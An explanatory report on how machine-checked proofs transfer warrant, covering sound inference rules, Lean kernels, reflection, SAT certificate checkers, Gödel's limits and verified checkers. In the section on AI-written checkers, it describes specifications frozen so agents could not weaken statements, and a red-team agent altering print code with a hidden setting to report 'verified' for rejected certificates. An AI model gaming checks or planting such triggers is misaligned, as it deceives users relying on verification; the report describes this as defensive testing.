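# How formal verification transfers warrant from proven inference rules to AI-derived conclusions

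## What are warrant, soundness and formal verification?

Formal verification is the use of logic and computation to establish claims stated in precise mathematical terms. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the introductory textbook for Lean, gives roughly this definition and applies it both to ordinary theorems and to claims that a piece of hardware, a program or a network protocol meets its specification. In either case, someone writes the claim and its proof in an artificial language with exact rules, and a computer checks the proof step by step. A program for writing and checking proofs this way is called a proof assistant. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, has the widest following, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar.

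For decades people used proof assistants mostly to check arguments they already had. The four-colour theorem about maps received its full formal proof in 2005, 29 years after the original proof, and the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres followed in 2014 after more than a decade of work (Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). AI systems now write formal proofs themselves, some of them too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Formalisation has also become faster. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced on 8 September had taken 17 hours to formalise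 and check in Lean. A reader who cannot follow such a proof still has to decide how much to believe based on a computer's check.

### Warrant

Warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, such as evidence, a proof or reliable testimony. Philosophers use the word in different ways. The Rebus Community's *Epistemic Justification*, an open textbook, treats it as one of several names for a good reason to believe something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes a kind of warrant that a person can have without any evidence available to her, as some philosophers think happens with perception and memory. A sense wide enough to cover both is useful here because someone who relies on a proof checker may be reasonable in believing a theorem without being able to produce any step of the proof. A warranted belief can still be false, as when someone reads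 a normally reliable thermometer on the day it breaks.

Arguments can pass warrant along. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), Ted looks at his phone on a winter morning, sees that the temperature is −30 °C, and concludes that he has never been out in such cold. His reason for the conclusion runs through his reason for the premise. Philosophers call this transmission of warrant. The encyclopedia's account, which it states for justification, has three parts:

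- the person has justification for a premise *p*, based on some evidence;
- the person knows that the conclusion *q* is deducible from *p*;
- at least part of the person's justification for *q* comes from those two facts.

An example with twins shows why the third part is needed. Suppose you know that Jessica and Jocelyn look identical. You see a girl who looks like Jessica, take her to be Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid. But her looks support "this is Jessica" only if you already have an independent reason to rule out Jocelyn, so the argument gives you no new reason to rule her out. If you had seen Jessica's passport instead, the same inference would have given you one. Whether an argument transmits warrant therefore depends partly on where the warrant for its premises came from.

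Formal verification bears most directly on the second part. Ted can see at a glance that his conclusion follows, but a derivation of a million steps is too long for anyone to grasp that way, so readers have to rely on the checker's verdict instead of their own grasp of the argument. Philosophers disagree about how good a substitute it is.

### Valid arguments and sound rules

An argument has a conclusion and, usually, one or more premises, which are the statements it takes as given. It is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. The premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises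 were.

An inference rule permits drawing a conclusion of one form from premises of given forms. Modus ponens, the standard example, permits inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Affirming the consequent is the similar pattern of inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". One can compare the two by listing every combination of truth and falsehood for P and Q. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

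| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The premises of modus ponens, "if P then Q" and "P", are both true only in the top row, where Q is also true, so the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Affirming the consequent infers P from "if P then Q" and "Q". These premises are both true in the top row, but also in the row where P is false and Q is true, so the rule can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, if the street is wet whenever it has rained, and the street is wet, it doesn't follow that it has rained, because a burst water main could also have wet the street.

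A rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Modus ponens is sound, but affirming the consequent is not. An unsound rule can still produce many true conclusions, so a record of good results does not establish soundness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that uses a close relative of affirming the consequent: all popes live in the Vatican, and John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. It treats both premises and the conclusion as true. But the same pattern leads from the true premises that all basketballs are round and that the Earth is round to the false conclusion that the Earth is a basketball.

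Textbooks also call an argument *sound* when it is valid and all its premises are true. The toaster argument is not sound in this sense, although it breaks no rule of logic. The soundness of a *rule*, or of a whole system of rules, does not guarantee that the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines a system as sound if every argument derivable by its rules is valid, so no deduction in the system goes from true premises to a false conclusion. Below, "soundness" always means this property of rules and systems.

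A single soundness result covers every derivation in a system, so anyone who accepts it only needs to check that a particular derivation follows the rules. This is difficult in ordinary language, because a sentence's logical form can be ambiguous. The encyclopedia's example is "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy." Suppose John is a bachelor and Joe is crazy. The sentence is false if it means that John is married and one of the other two claims holds, but true if it means that either the first two claims both hold or Joe is crazy. A formal language uses parentheses to show which reading is meant. Once every sentence has exactly one reading, a program can decide whether a step fits a rule without understanding the subject matter.

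### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm that they are such a pair takes a few seconds. The product is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a computer search or a lucky guess. Similarly, finding a proof may take years, but checking one written out in full is mechanical, because each step either matches a rule or does not.

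Proof assistants exploit this difference. The kernel decides whether to accept a proof, and designers keep it small. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs. A much larger body of software helps people find proofs. It includes "tactics", small programs that fill in steps automatically. A faulty tactic may waste its user's time, but the kernel still has to check whatever it produces. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, put the main kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. They compare a formal proof to a cryptographic certificate, a short object that an untrusted party supplies and a simple procedure checks. They count people, tactics and AI systems all as untrusted.

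A proof can therefore come from a source that nobody has reason to trust. A language model can write fluent mathematics with a gap in the argument, which a reader has to find. If the model writes a formal proof instead, the gap is a step that matches no rule, and a correctly working kernel rejects it. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that readers of a machine-written proof need to trust the checker but can ignore the quality of the model's reasoning. Much then depends on the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes AI-generated proofs that no person has reviewed with malicious ones, meaning code that may trick the user or exploit bugs, and sets out stricter checks for high-risk cases.

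A very small theorem shows what a kernel does. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* state and prove modus ponens in two lines:

```lean
theorem modus_ponens {P Q : Prop} : (P → Q) → P → Q :=
  fun f p => f p
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any propositions P and Q, if P implies Q, then if P holds, Q holds. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proposition as a *type* (a category of object) and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is then a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The second line takes a proof `f` that P implies Q and a proof `p` of P, and applies `f` to `p`.

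The kernel computes the type of the expression on the second line and compares it with the type stated on the first. Here `f` takes a proof of P, and `p` is a proof of P, so applying `f` to `p` is valid and gives a proof of Q. The whole expression therefore has the type `(P → Q) → P → Q`, which matches the stated type, so the kernel accepts it regardless of what P and Q are about.

In Lean, affirming the consequent is the statement `(P → Q) → Q → P`. Someone who tried to prove it by applying the function `f : P → Q` would need a proof of P but have only a proof of Q, so Lean would report a type error. No other proof exists, as long as Lean's logic is consistent, because the statement is false when P is false and Q is true.

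### Four conditions

When a kernel accepts a proof, it establishes only that a certain formal statement follows, by certain rules, from certain axioms and definitions. A person who believes a claim on that basis relies on four conditions.

1. The rules preserve truth.
2. The derivation really uses only those rules.
3. The premises are true.
4. The formal statement expresses the claim.

If all four conditions hold, the claim is true. The rest of this report is organised around them because each can fail while the other three hold, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

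A checker that faithfully enforced affirming the consequent would violate only the condition on rules. A checker with good rules but a programming error might accept a step that none of the rules allow, and the result would then not be a real derivation under those rules. The textbook for Lean gives an example of a false premise, in which a user declares as an axiom that the proposition `False` has a proof and then derives that 1 equals 0. The kernel is correct to accept this derivation, since every step follows the rules.

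Failures of the last kind can be harder to notice. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, imagines someone who wants to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but whose formal statement is about prime numbers equal to 4. Lean accepts a short proof, and the theorem is true because no prime equals 4, but it doesn't show that primes greater than 2 are odd. The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses what the author meant.

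The Lean Language Reference gives much the same list in its practical guidance. Its strictest procedure runs a suspect proof in an isolated environment, replays it through one or more checkers, and compares what it proves with a statement that a trusted person wrote separately. Even then, according to the reference, the user is assuming that Lean's logic is sound, that the surrounding tools work, that no single bug affects all the checkers used, and that the trusted statement contains no human error. The list has no separate entry for premises. In pure mathematics, an earlier check in the same guide largely covers them by confirming that a theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A conclusion about the load on a bridge would also need premises about steel and traffic, which no list of axioms could establish.

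Warrant for the claim requires some reason to think that the conditions hold, and a little arithmetic shows how the reasons combine. Let ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and ε₄ be the probabilities, on a person's evidence, that each condition fails. Since the claim is true whenever all four hold,

probability that the claim is true ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄).

The inequality holds whether or not the possible failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three conditions each have a one in a million chance of failing, and that there is a one in twenty chance that somebody mistranslated the claim. The derivation then guarantees a probability of just under 95 per cent. Making the kernel a thousand times more reliable would barely change that figure, but spending an hour reading the formal statement might raise it considerably.

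## What does a machine-checked soundness proof of a rule establish?

The first of the four conditions is that the rules preserve truth. A four-row truth table showed this for modus ponens. Resolution, a rule central to many automated reasoning programs, permits inferring "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". Its table would have eight rows, but a short argument covers them all. If both premises are true, then C is true when A is true, and B is true when A is false, so "B or C" is true in either case.

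- If A is true, then "not-A" is false, so "not-A or C" can only be true because C is true. Then "B or C" is true.
- If A is false, then "A or B" can only be true because B is true. Then "B or C" is again true.

A, B and C can be any statements at all, so the argument covers every use of the rule.

The same method fails for affirming the consequent. The conclusion is P, so the case where P is true is trivial. The case where P is false would have to contradict the premises, but the earlier truth table has a row where P is false and both premises are true. That row is a counterexample to the rule, so no other proof can work either.

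Lean can check the proof for resolution:

```lean
theorem resolution {A B C : Prop} (h₁ : A ∨ B) (h₂ : ¬A ∨ C) : B ∨ C :=
  match h₁, h₂ with
  | .inr b, _       => .inl b
  | .inl _, .inr c  => .inr c
  | .inl a, .inl na => absurd a na
```

This version splits into cases by which half of each premise holds. "B or C" follows if B holds, or if A and C both hold. The remaining case, A together with not-A, is impossible, and `absurd` closes it. A reader can see unaided that a rule this small is sound, so the kernel's check adds little. It adds more when a system has many rules, some with restrictions that are easy to get slightly wrong.

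### From one rule to a whole system

Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ when some derivation that follows the rules leads from the premises in the set Γ to the conclusion φ. They write Γ ⊨ φ when φ is true in every situation in which all the premises in Γ are true. The first relation concerns only rule-following and the second only truth. The soundness theorem connects them:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ.

The usual proof is by induction on the length of the derivation. A one-line derivation states a member of Γ, which is true wherever Γ is. For a derivation of *n* lines, we assume that the theorem holds for all shorter ones. If the last line, φ, follows by modus ponens from "if ψ then φ" and ψ, then each of those earlier lines ends a shorter derivation and is therefore true wherever Γ is. Modus ponens preserves truth, so φ is true there too. Every other rule needs a similar argument. Once all the rules are covered,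 the theorem holds for derivations of one line, therefore of two, and so on up to 17 million.

Some rules involve temporary assumptions. To prove "if φ then ψ", a mathematician may assume φ, derive ψ, and then drop the assumption. The lines in between depend on φ, which may well be false. The induction still works because the theorem covers every set of premises, including Γ with φ added. Applied to that set, it shows that ψ is true wherever Γ and φ both are, so "if φ then ψ" is true there too. Where Γ is true but φ is false, "if φ then ψ" is true by the truth table.

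### Defining a logic inside a proof assistant

The Lean proof of resolution used Lean's own "or", but a theorem about all derivations has to treat formulas and derivations as objects, just as a theorem about primes treats numbers as objects. Viana does this in *Proving the consistency of Logic in Lean* for classical first-order logic with equality, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". The work consists mostly of three definitions.

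A formula is a relation between terms, an equation, the constant "false", "if φ then ψ", or "for all x, φ", where φ and ψ are formulas. Viana defines the other connectives from these.

Derivability, written Γ ⊢ φ, is the collection of derivations of φ from Γ. Ten rules, including modus ponens and the rule for temporary assumptions, generate these derivations.

A structure consists of a non-empty domain of objects and a meaning for each function and relation symbol. Given a structure and a value for each variable, the formula "for all x, φ" is true if φ is true for every value of x in the domain. The formula "if φ then ψ" is true if the truth of φ implies, by Lean's own implication, the truth of ψ.

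The theorem can then be stated in one line, `soundness : Γ ⊢ φ → Γ ⊨ φ`. Viana proves it by induction on derivations, with one case for each rule. The case for "for all" shows how such a proof catches mistakes. The rule permits going from φ to "for all x, φ" only if x does not occur free in the premises, meaning that no premise assumes anything about x in particular. Without that restriction, one could assume "x is even" and conclude "every number is even". The soundness proof for this rule needs the premises to stay true when x takes a different value, which the restriction guarantees. If the definition omitted the restriction, this case could not be proved.

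Viana also derives that the calculus is consistent. If it could derive "false" from no premises, "false" would be true in every structure, but by definition it is true in none. The calculus is a modest logic, and the proof uses the much stronger logic of Lean. Proving Lean's own logic sound is considerably harder.

### Reflection

Anyone who wants to apply a soundness theorem to a particular conclusion still has to show that a derivation exists. Building it inside the proof assistant, one step at a time, can use up the computer's memory. *Reflection* replaces that construction with a calculation. Someone writes a checking program in the proof assistant's own language and proves, once, that for every certificate *c* and every claim φ in the relevant class:

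check(*c*, φ) = true implies φ.

To prove a particular claim φ, one runs the program on a certificate. If the program returns "true", the theorem yields φ. The theorem covers every possible certificate, so where the certificate comes from doesn't matter here either. A bad certificate can make the program return "false", but the theorem still holds.

Most work of this kind concerns SAT solvers. A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and looks for a way to make them all true together. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the answer by substitution. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there is nothing to look at, and a user needs a certificate. Take these four clauses:

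1. p or q
2. not-p or q
3. p or not-q
4. not-p or not-q

Three resolution steps refute them:

5. q (from 1 and 2, resolving on p)
6. not-q (from 3 and 4, resolving on p)
7. the empty clause (from 5 and 6, resolving on q)

Strictly, line 5 is "q or q" with the repetition removed. The empty clause is an "or" with no alternatives left, so it cannot be true. Resolution preserves truth, so any assignment that made the original four clauses true would also make the empty clause true. Therefore, no such assignment exists. With two variables, a reader can confirm this by hand, since each clause excludes one of the four assignments. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ assignments, but a certificate works the same way.

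A checker for such certificates is a simple program. For each new line, it looks up the two clauses named, confirms that one contains the variable and the other its negation, and joins the remaining literals into a new clause. It returns "true" if it reaches the empty clause. Its soundness proof is another induction, which shows that every clause it stores follows from the original ones.

Suppose a faulty solver cancelled both p and q between clauses 1 and 4, reaching the empty clause in one step. That would be a mistake, because both clauses are true when p is true and q is false. The checker would cancel only p, get "q or not-q", and return "false" for a certificate that ended with that step.

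Practical solvers often write certificates in a more compact format called LRAT, in which each line that adds a clause also lists the earlier clauses that justify it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) refutes the same four clauses in two lines. The first line adds the clause p, because if p were false, clause 1 would force q to be true, which would make clause 3 false. The second adds the empty clause, because p and clause 2 force q to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Since each line lists the clauses it relies on, the checker doesn't have to search for them, which keeps it small enough to prove correct.

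### PBLean and the trust in compiled code

In *PBLEAN*, Szeider (2026) applies reflection to solvers that work with weighted sums of 0–1 variables instead of clauses. A typical constraint is 3x₁ + 5x₂ ≥ 4. One of the solvers' rules divides a constraint by a number and rounds up. For example, dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 3 by 2 gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which rounds up to x + y ≥ 2 because x + y must be a whole number. The resulting tool, PBLean, relies on 15 Lean lemmas, most of which show that an operation like this one preserves truth.

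These rules can give far shorter proofs than resolution. The pigeonhole principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, the pigeons cannot each have their own hole. Resolution proofs of it grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, while proofs by weighted sums grow only polynomially.

PBLean can either construct an explicit proof for the kernel to check or use reflection. Szeider compared the two methods on the problem of how many points one can pick from a Paley graph, a highly regular network, with no two connected. Szeider stopped the explicit method after 60 seconds.

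| Points in the graph | Lines in the certificate | Explicit proof | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 233 | 20 s | 0.9 s |
| 53 | 1,848 | over 60 s | 3.5 s |
| 101 | 62,924 | over 60 s | 200 s |

The reflection method is faster, but it requires trusting Lean's compiler. The compiler turns the checker into machine code, the computer runs it, and the answer "true" enters the proof as an axiom. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so a compiler bug could produce a false theorem, as Szeider acknowledges. He offers the explicit method as a fallback for anyone unwilling to take that risk, but it only works on small cases.

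According to the Lean Language Reference, external checkers cannot recheck proofs that rely on Lean's compiler, because they have no access to it. The strictest validation procedure is therefore not available for these proofs. The reference also notes that a programmer can attach a faster replacement to a function. The compiled program then uses the replacement, and users have to trust that it behaves identically to the original. PBLean does this for its store of constraints, so the program runs with a different data structure from the one the proof covers.

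Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each computation of this kind instead of one general axiom about the compiler. This makes the dependence easier to see without reducing it. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2026), Kim Morrison suggested a note telling users of one such tactic that they need not trust the SAT solver at all, but are trusting the tactic's verification code.

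CakePB is faster than PBLean and has a smaller trusted base. It is a stand-alone verified checker, compiled to machine code by a verified compiler, and it handles the 101-point graph in under a second. But it only outputs a verdict, whereas PBLean produces a Lean theorem that can serve as a step in a longer proof. Szeider combines this theorem with a Lean proof that the constraints correctly express the question about graphs, so the final theorem is about the graph rather than the constraints.

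The method also scales much further. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, describes a tool that checks a certificate while the solver is still writing it. One resulting theorem states that 312 is the smallest *n* for which every red-blue colouring of the numbers from 1 to *n* contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. Its certificates came to 25.9 terabytes, and it depends on 914,425 computation axioms. Szeider points out that the axioms all rely on the same compiler and runtime, so a million of them require no more trusted code than one. That seems right about the code, although more runs give a rare hardware fault more chances to occur.

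He also tested 13 deliberate faults, such as swapped sections, a changed digit and garbage bytes in mid-stream. Lean did not produce a theorem in any of these tests.

Szeider's largest experiment still shows a risk of relying on compiled computation. It tested the claim that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. Solvers split the problem into 312,418 cases and produced 174 terabytes of certificates, all of which passed. Szeider does not claim the combined theorem, however, because an earlier version of the tool used the same name for the incoming certificate in every case. The axioms therefore amounted to claims that the same certificate refuted many different formulas. Those claims contradict each other, and anything can be derived from contradictory axioms. Each individual check worked as intended, but the way Lean recorded the results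 was faulty.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Once a rule is proven sound, it doesn't matter where a certificate came from. Philipp applies the same idea to the origin of the checker. In his system, AI agents wrote every definition, proof and line of code, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

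For most certificate formats, agents wrote a specification in Isabelle, along with a checker and a proof that whatever the checker accepts is true. Isabelle then generated an executable program from the checker. Other agents wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust and used the verification tool Verus to prove it correct against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. After review, the system froze the specifications so that agents could not make a proof easier by weakening the statement to be proved. Each product came with a list of everything a user still had to trust.

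The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The specifications for human review are about 2,500 lines of Isabelle, plus about the same number of lines in the Rust copies. The Isabelle specification for LRAT is 26 lines long.

Verus translates a program and its specification into logical queries and accepts the program if a solver called z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for each one. Its weakness is that it relies on z3's results, so the agents extended z3 to produce certificates. Their checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, including the packages that contain the Rust checkers. The other packages were small example programs, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight written by an agent, so, as Philipp says, the perfect score does not estimate how the system would do on other people's code. In a separate test on logic programs, 15,662 of 15,693 runs produced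 proofs that both checkers accepted, and the other 31 yielded no valid proof. Certification was also practical, and on large certificates the Rust checker for LRAT was about as fast as the fastest unverified one.

Philipp then tried to get false claims past the system. The checkers rejected all five forged LRAT certificates, but the surrounding software had six gaps. For instance, a tool that scanned the code for unproved assumptions missed one hidden in a file type it didn't read. After he closed the gaps, the same attacks failed when he reran them, but this doesn't show that a new one would.

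These are one author's results on his own system, and nearly all the agents used the same model, so an agent and its reviewer could misread a specification in the same way. But the results have some outside confirmation. Comparisons with the verified checkers and other independent tests found errors in widely used solvers, and the maintainers of the solvers z3 and clasp fixed several of them within days.

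### What the theorem leaves open

A soundness theorem establishes that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. A certificate for "unsatisfiable" shows that a list of clauses cannot all be true, whether or not the clauses describe anything correctly. Philipp found a solver, Sundance, that ignored commands to withdraw an assumption. It reported a contradiction between "x = 1" and "x = 2" after the input had withdrawn "x = 1". The verified checker correctly accepted the certificate because the two equations do conflict, even though they were not both premises of the problem.

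The theorem also depends on its definition of "true". If a careless definition counted every formula as true, affirming the consequent would be sound by that definition, with a one-line proof. Realistic errors are subtler. The agents in Philipp's project had to define the meaning of programs in one of Verus's internal languages. Their definition failed four of six independent reviews, and reviewers found, among other problems, that it allowed false axioms. The automatic validator had reported full success every time. Another definition, for logic programs, agreed with an existing solver on 958 small test programs. That is good evidence for the definition, but tests cannot prove that it captures what people mean.

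The program that runs may also differ from the one that was proved correct. The theorem concerns a mathematical function called "check", but the answer comes from machine code on a physical computer, together with whatever prints the result. In an early version of Philipp's LRAT checker, swapping two exit commands made the program print "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. The altered program still passed verification because the proof did not cover the printing. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of exit command. Later an attacking agent changed the printing function itself, so that a hidden setting made it print "verified" for a rejected certificate, and that change also passed. Because the proof could not cover the printing code, Philipp froze that code and had a tool refuse any change to it.

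Soundness does not guarantee that everything that follows from the premises can be derived from them. That converse property, that Γ ⊢ φ whenever Γ ⊨ φ, is called *completeness*. First-order logic has complete systems of rules. Resolution alone cannot derive "p or q" from "p", although it follows, but it can refute every unsatisfiable list of clauses. A checker that rejected everything would be sound but not complete, and Philipp notes that his LRAT theorem would still hold for a checker with a hidden trigger that made it reject valid certificates. Rejection by a sound checker is therefore no reason to think a claim false, even though acceptance is a reason to believe it.

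### Rules that do not preserve truth

Some useful rules do not preserve truth, so "sound" has to mean something else for them. A simple example is the "without loss of generality" step in ordinary mathematics. To show that three pigeons cannot each have one of two holes to themselves, PBLean can add the assumption that pigeon 1 is in hole 1. This doesn't follow from the premises, since pigeon 1 might be in hole 2. But if an arrangement with pigeon 1 in hole 2 worked, swapping the holes would give a working arrangement with pigeon 1 in hole 1. The new assumption therefore cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable, so a contradiction derived from it still shows that the original problem has no solution. The induction still works, but each step now preserves a different property, which is that if the original constraints have a solution, so does the current list.

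Whether such a step is safe depends on the rest of the system. LRAT includes such steps, which are sound for plain clauses, where every variable is free to be true or false. Philipp excludes them from his format for z3, where variables can stand for statements such as "x > 0" and "x < 0". A step that changes the value of one of these variables may contradict arithmetic.

With probabilistic reasoning, one option is to move the uncertainty into the conclusion. Suppose that rain is at least 90 per cent likely, and that if it rains, the match is at least 90 per cent likely to stop. "The match will stop" does not follow. What does follow is that the match is at least 81 per cent likely to stop, because

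P(stop) ≥ P(rain) × P(stop | rain) ≥ 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

As a rule about probabilities, this preserves truth in the ordinary sense, and a proof assistant can check that it does. The match may still go ahead, but that would not make the premises or the conclusion false. The source of the two 90 per cent figures is a question about the premises.

For procedures that use random numbers, a soundness theorem can instead bound the probability of error. The Miller–Rabin test checks a whole number for evidence that it is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. Any odd composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 4⁻²⁰, or about one in a trillion. This bound holds for each odd composite number separately. The probability that a number is composite given that it passed is different because it also depends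 on which numbers people test. For example, if someone tests only composite numbers, that probability is 1 for any number that passes.

Default rules are a harder case because new information can overturn their conclusions. "Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies" is reasonable until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Truth-preserving rules can't behave like this, because if φ is true in every situation where Γ is true, it is also true in every situation where Γ and some further premise are true. Some logics of default reasoning therefore use a weaker requirement, that the conclusion be true in the most normal situations where the premises are true, rather than in all of them. Rules can then be sound relative to that notion of normality.

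Philipp's checkers also cover answer-set programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and a rule can have an exception, such as "a bird flies unless it is a penguin". An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies all the rules and in which the facts and rules support each statement without circularity. If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, the only answer set contains "Tweety flies". To certify that conclusion, one can add the requirement that Tweety does not fly and have a solver produce a certificate that no answer set remains. Philipp's theorem guarantees that if the checker accepts the certificate, no such answer set exists. This establishes what the rules and facts jointly support. If Tweety is a penguin but the program omits that fact, the checker will correctly accept the certificate even though Tweety cannot fly.

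## Can a proof checker itself be proved sound?

A checker that enforces sound rules incorrectly can still accept a false conclusion, so the second of the four conditions is that a derivation uses only the permitted rules. Anyone who cannot read the derivation relies on a program to confirm this. Philipp and Szeider proved such programs correct for certificates with fairly simple rules. The kernel of a proof assistant is a harder case because its rules have to support nearly all of mathematics, and by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, any proof that such rules are sound needs an assumption that the rules cannot establish.

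### Two ways to build a checker

In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues developed a program called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), and HOL Light and Isabelle still follow its design. The design relies on a programming language with strict types. One type, `thm`, is for theorems, and only a few functions can produce a value of that type. A simplified kernel might offer the rest of the program this much:

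```ocaml
type thm
val assume       : term -> thm
val discharge    : term -> thm -> thm
val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm
```

The function `assume` takes any statement P and returns the theorem that P holds on the assumption P. `discharge` drops an assumption, so `discharge p (assume p)` gives "if P then P". `modus_ponens` takes two theorems, checks that one has the form "if P then Q" and that the other is P, and returns Q. If the check fails, it stops with an error.

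The first line of the listing hides how the kernel stores a theorem, so no other code can build one directly. A tactic can guess, search or query a language model, but it can get a `thm` only by calling these functions. None of them implements affirming the consequent, so no tactic can use that inference to produce a theorem.

Once `modus_ponens` has returned Q, an LCF system can discard the steps that led to it. This saves memory, but a sceptic who wants to recheck the theorem has to rerun the original program and trust the compiler to enforce the types.

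Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, from the late 1960s, took the other approach. The system writes out the complete proof, and a separate program checks it. Henk Barendregt later called the requirement that a small program can do this checking the *de Bruijn criterion*. When a system meets it, anyone with doubts can write their own checker. Rocq and Lean both produce such proofs, and the expression `fun f p => f p` from the modus ponens example is a complete one.

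Lean's developers use this freedom heavily. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The command `lake check` exports a whole project and has the official kernel recheck it in an isolated environment (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A "paranoid" setting adds four other kernels and a build of the official one that halts if its memory becomes corrupted.

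Complete proofs are large, however. A formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic has over 13 million lines, another Lean project has over 50 million, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale that far.

### What acceptance shows

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack imagines that someone hands you computer files and says they contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He distinguishes whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system from whether the statement they prove means the same as Fermat's Last Theorem, and no program can settle the second question.

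Pollack proposes using a simple program, one you have your own reasons to trust, to check whether the files contain a derivation. This replaces the problem of believing an enormous proof with that of believing a short program, which is more like reading an ordinary proof in a journal. Pollack concedes that, unlike a proof worked through in one's head, this method relies partly on empirical knowledge, because the program's answer depends on how a physical machine behaved.

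Pollack also assumes that you already believe the formal system is consistent. Running more checkers cannot justify that belief, because thirty-six programs that all correctly implemented an inconsistent logic would accept a proof that 1 equals 0.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers and express the consistency of a system T as a statement of arithmetic, "no number codes a proof in T that 0 = 1". Logicians write this statement Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, concerns any system T whose axioms a computer could list and which includes enough arithmetic:

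if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about a kernel. If a system's rules are sound and its axioms are true, it never proves that 0 = 1, so a proof that the system is sound also proves it consistent. The theorem implies that Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Any proof that Lean's logic is sound must therefore assume something that Lean's logic cannot prove.

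People usually work in a strictly stronger system, but they don't have to. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic using a weaker form of arithmetic plus one powerful principle about infinite orderings. The resulting system and elementary arithmetic each prove some things the other cannot.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof inside T of Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, would show that T is inconsistent.

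The claim that a proof checker is correct combines two claims. The first is that the rules of its logic never lead to a contradiction. The second is that every file the program accepts contains a derivation under those rules. Gödel's theorem only stops a system from proving the first claim about its own logic. The second concerns finite strings of symbols, and a system can prove it for its own checker. Since ordinary programming errors affect only the program, one can rule them out while still taking the logic on trust.

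### Proofs about HOL Light, Milawa, Candle and Rocq

In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison studied a kernel of about 400 lines. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen (2015) verified Milawa, a theorem prover Davis had written in Lisp. Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues (2022) built Candle, a verified copy of HOL Light. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for Rocq as part of the MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq. These proofs rest on different assumptions, and some extend closer to the hardware than others.

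| System | Result | Main assumption | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | The logic is consistent and the kernel's rules are sound | An extra axiom for a larger universe of sets | Detailed model of the kernel |
| Milawa | The program prints only true theorems | The logic of the prover HOL4 | Machine code |
| Candle | Every theorem the program exports is valid | HOL4's logic, plus a universe of sets that HOL4 cannot prove to exist | Machine code |
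| MetaCoq | The checker accepts only what Rocq's typing rules allow | Every computation in Rocq's logic comes to an end | Program written in Rocq |

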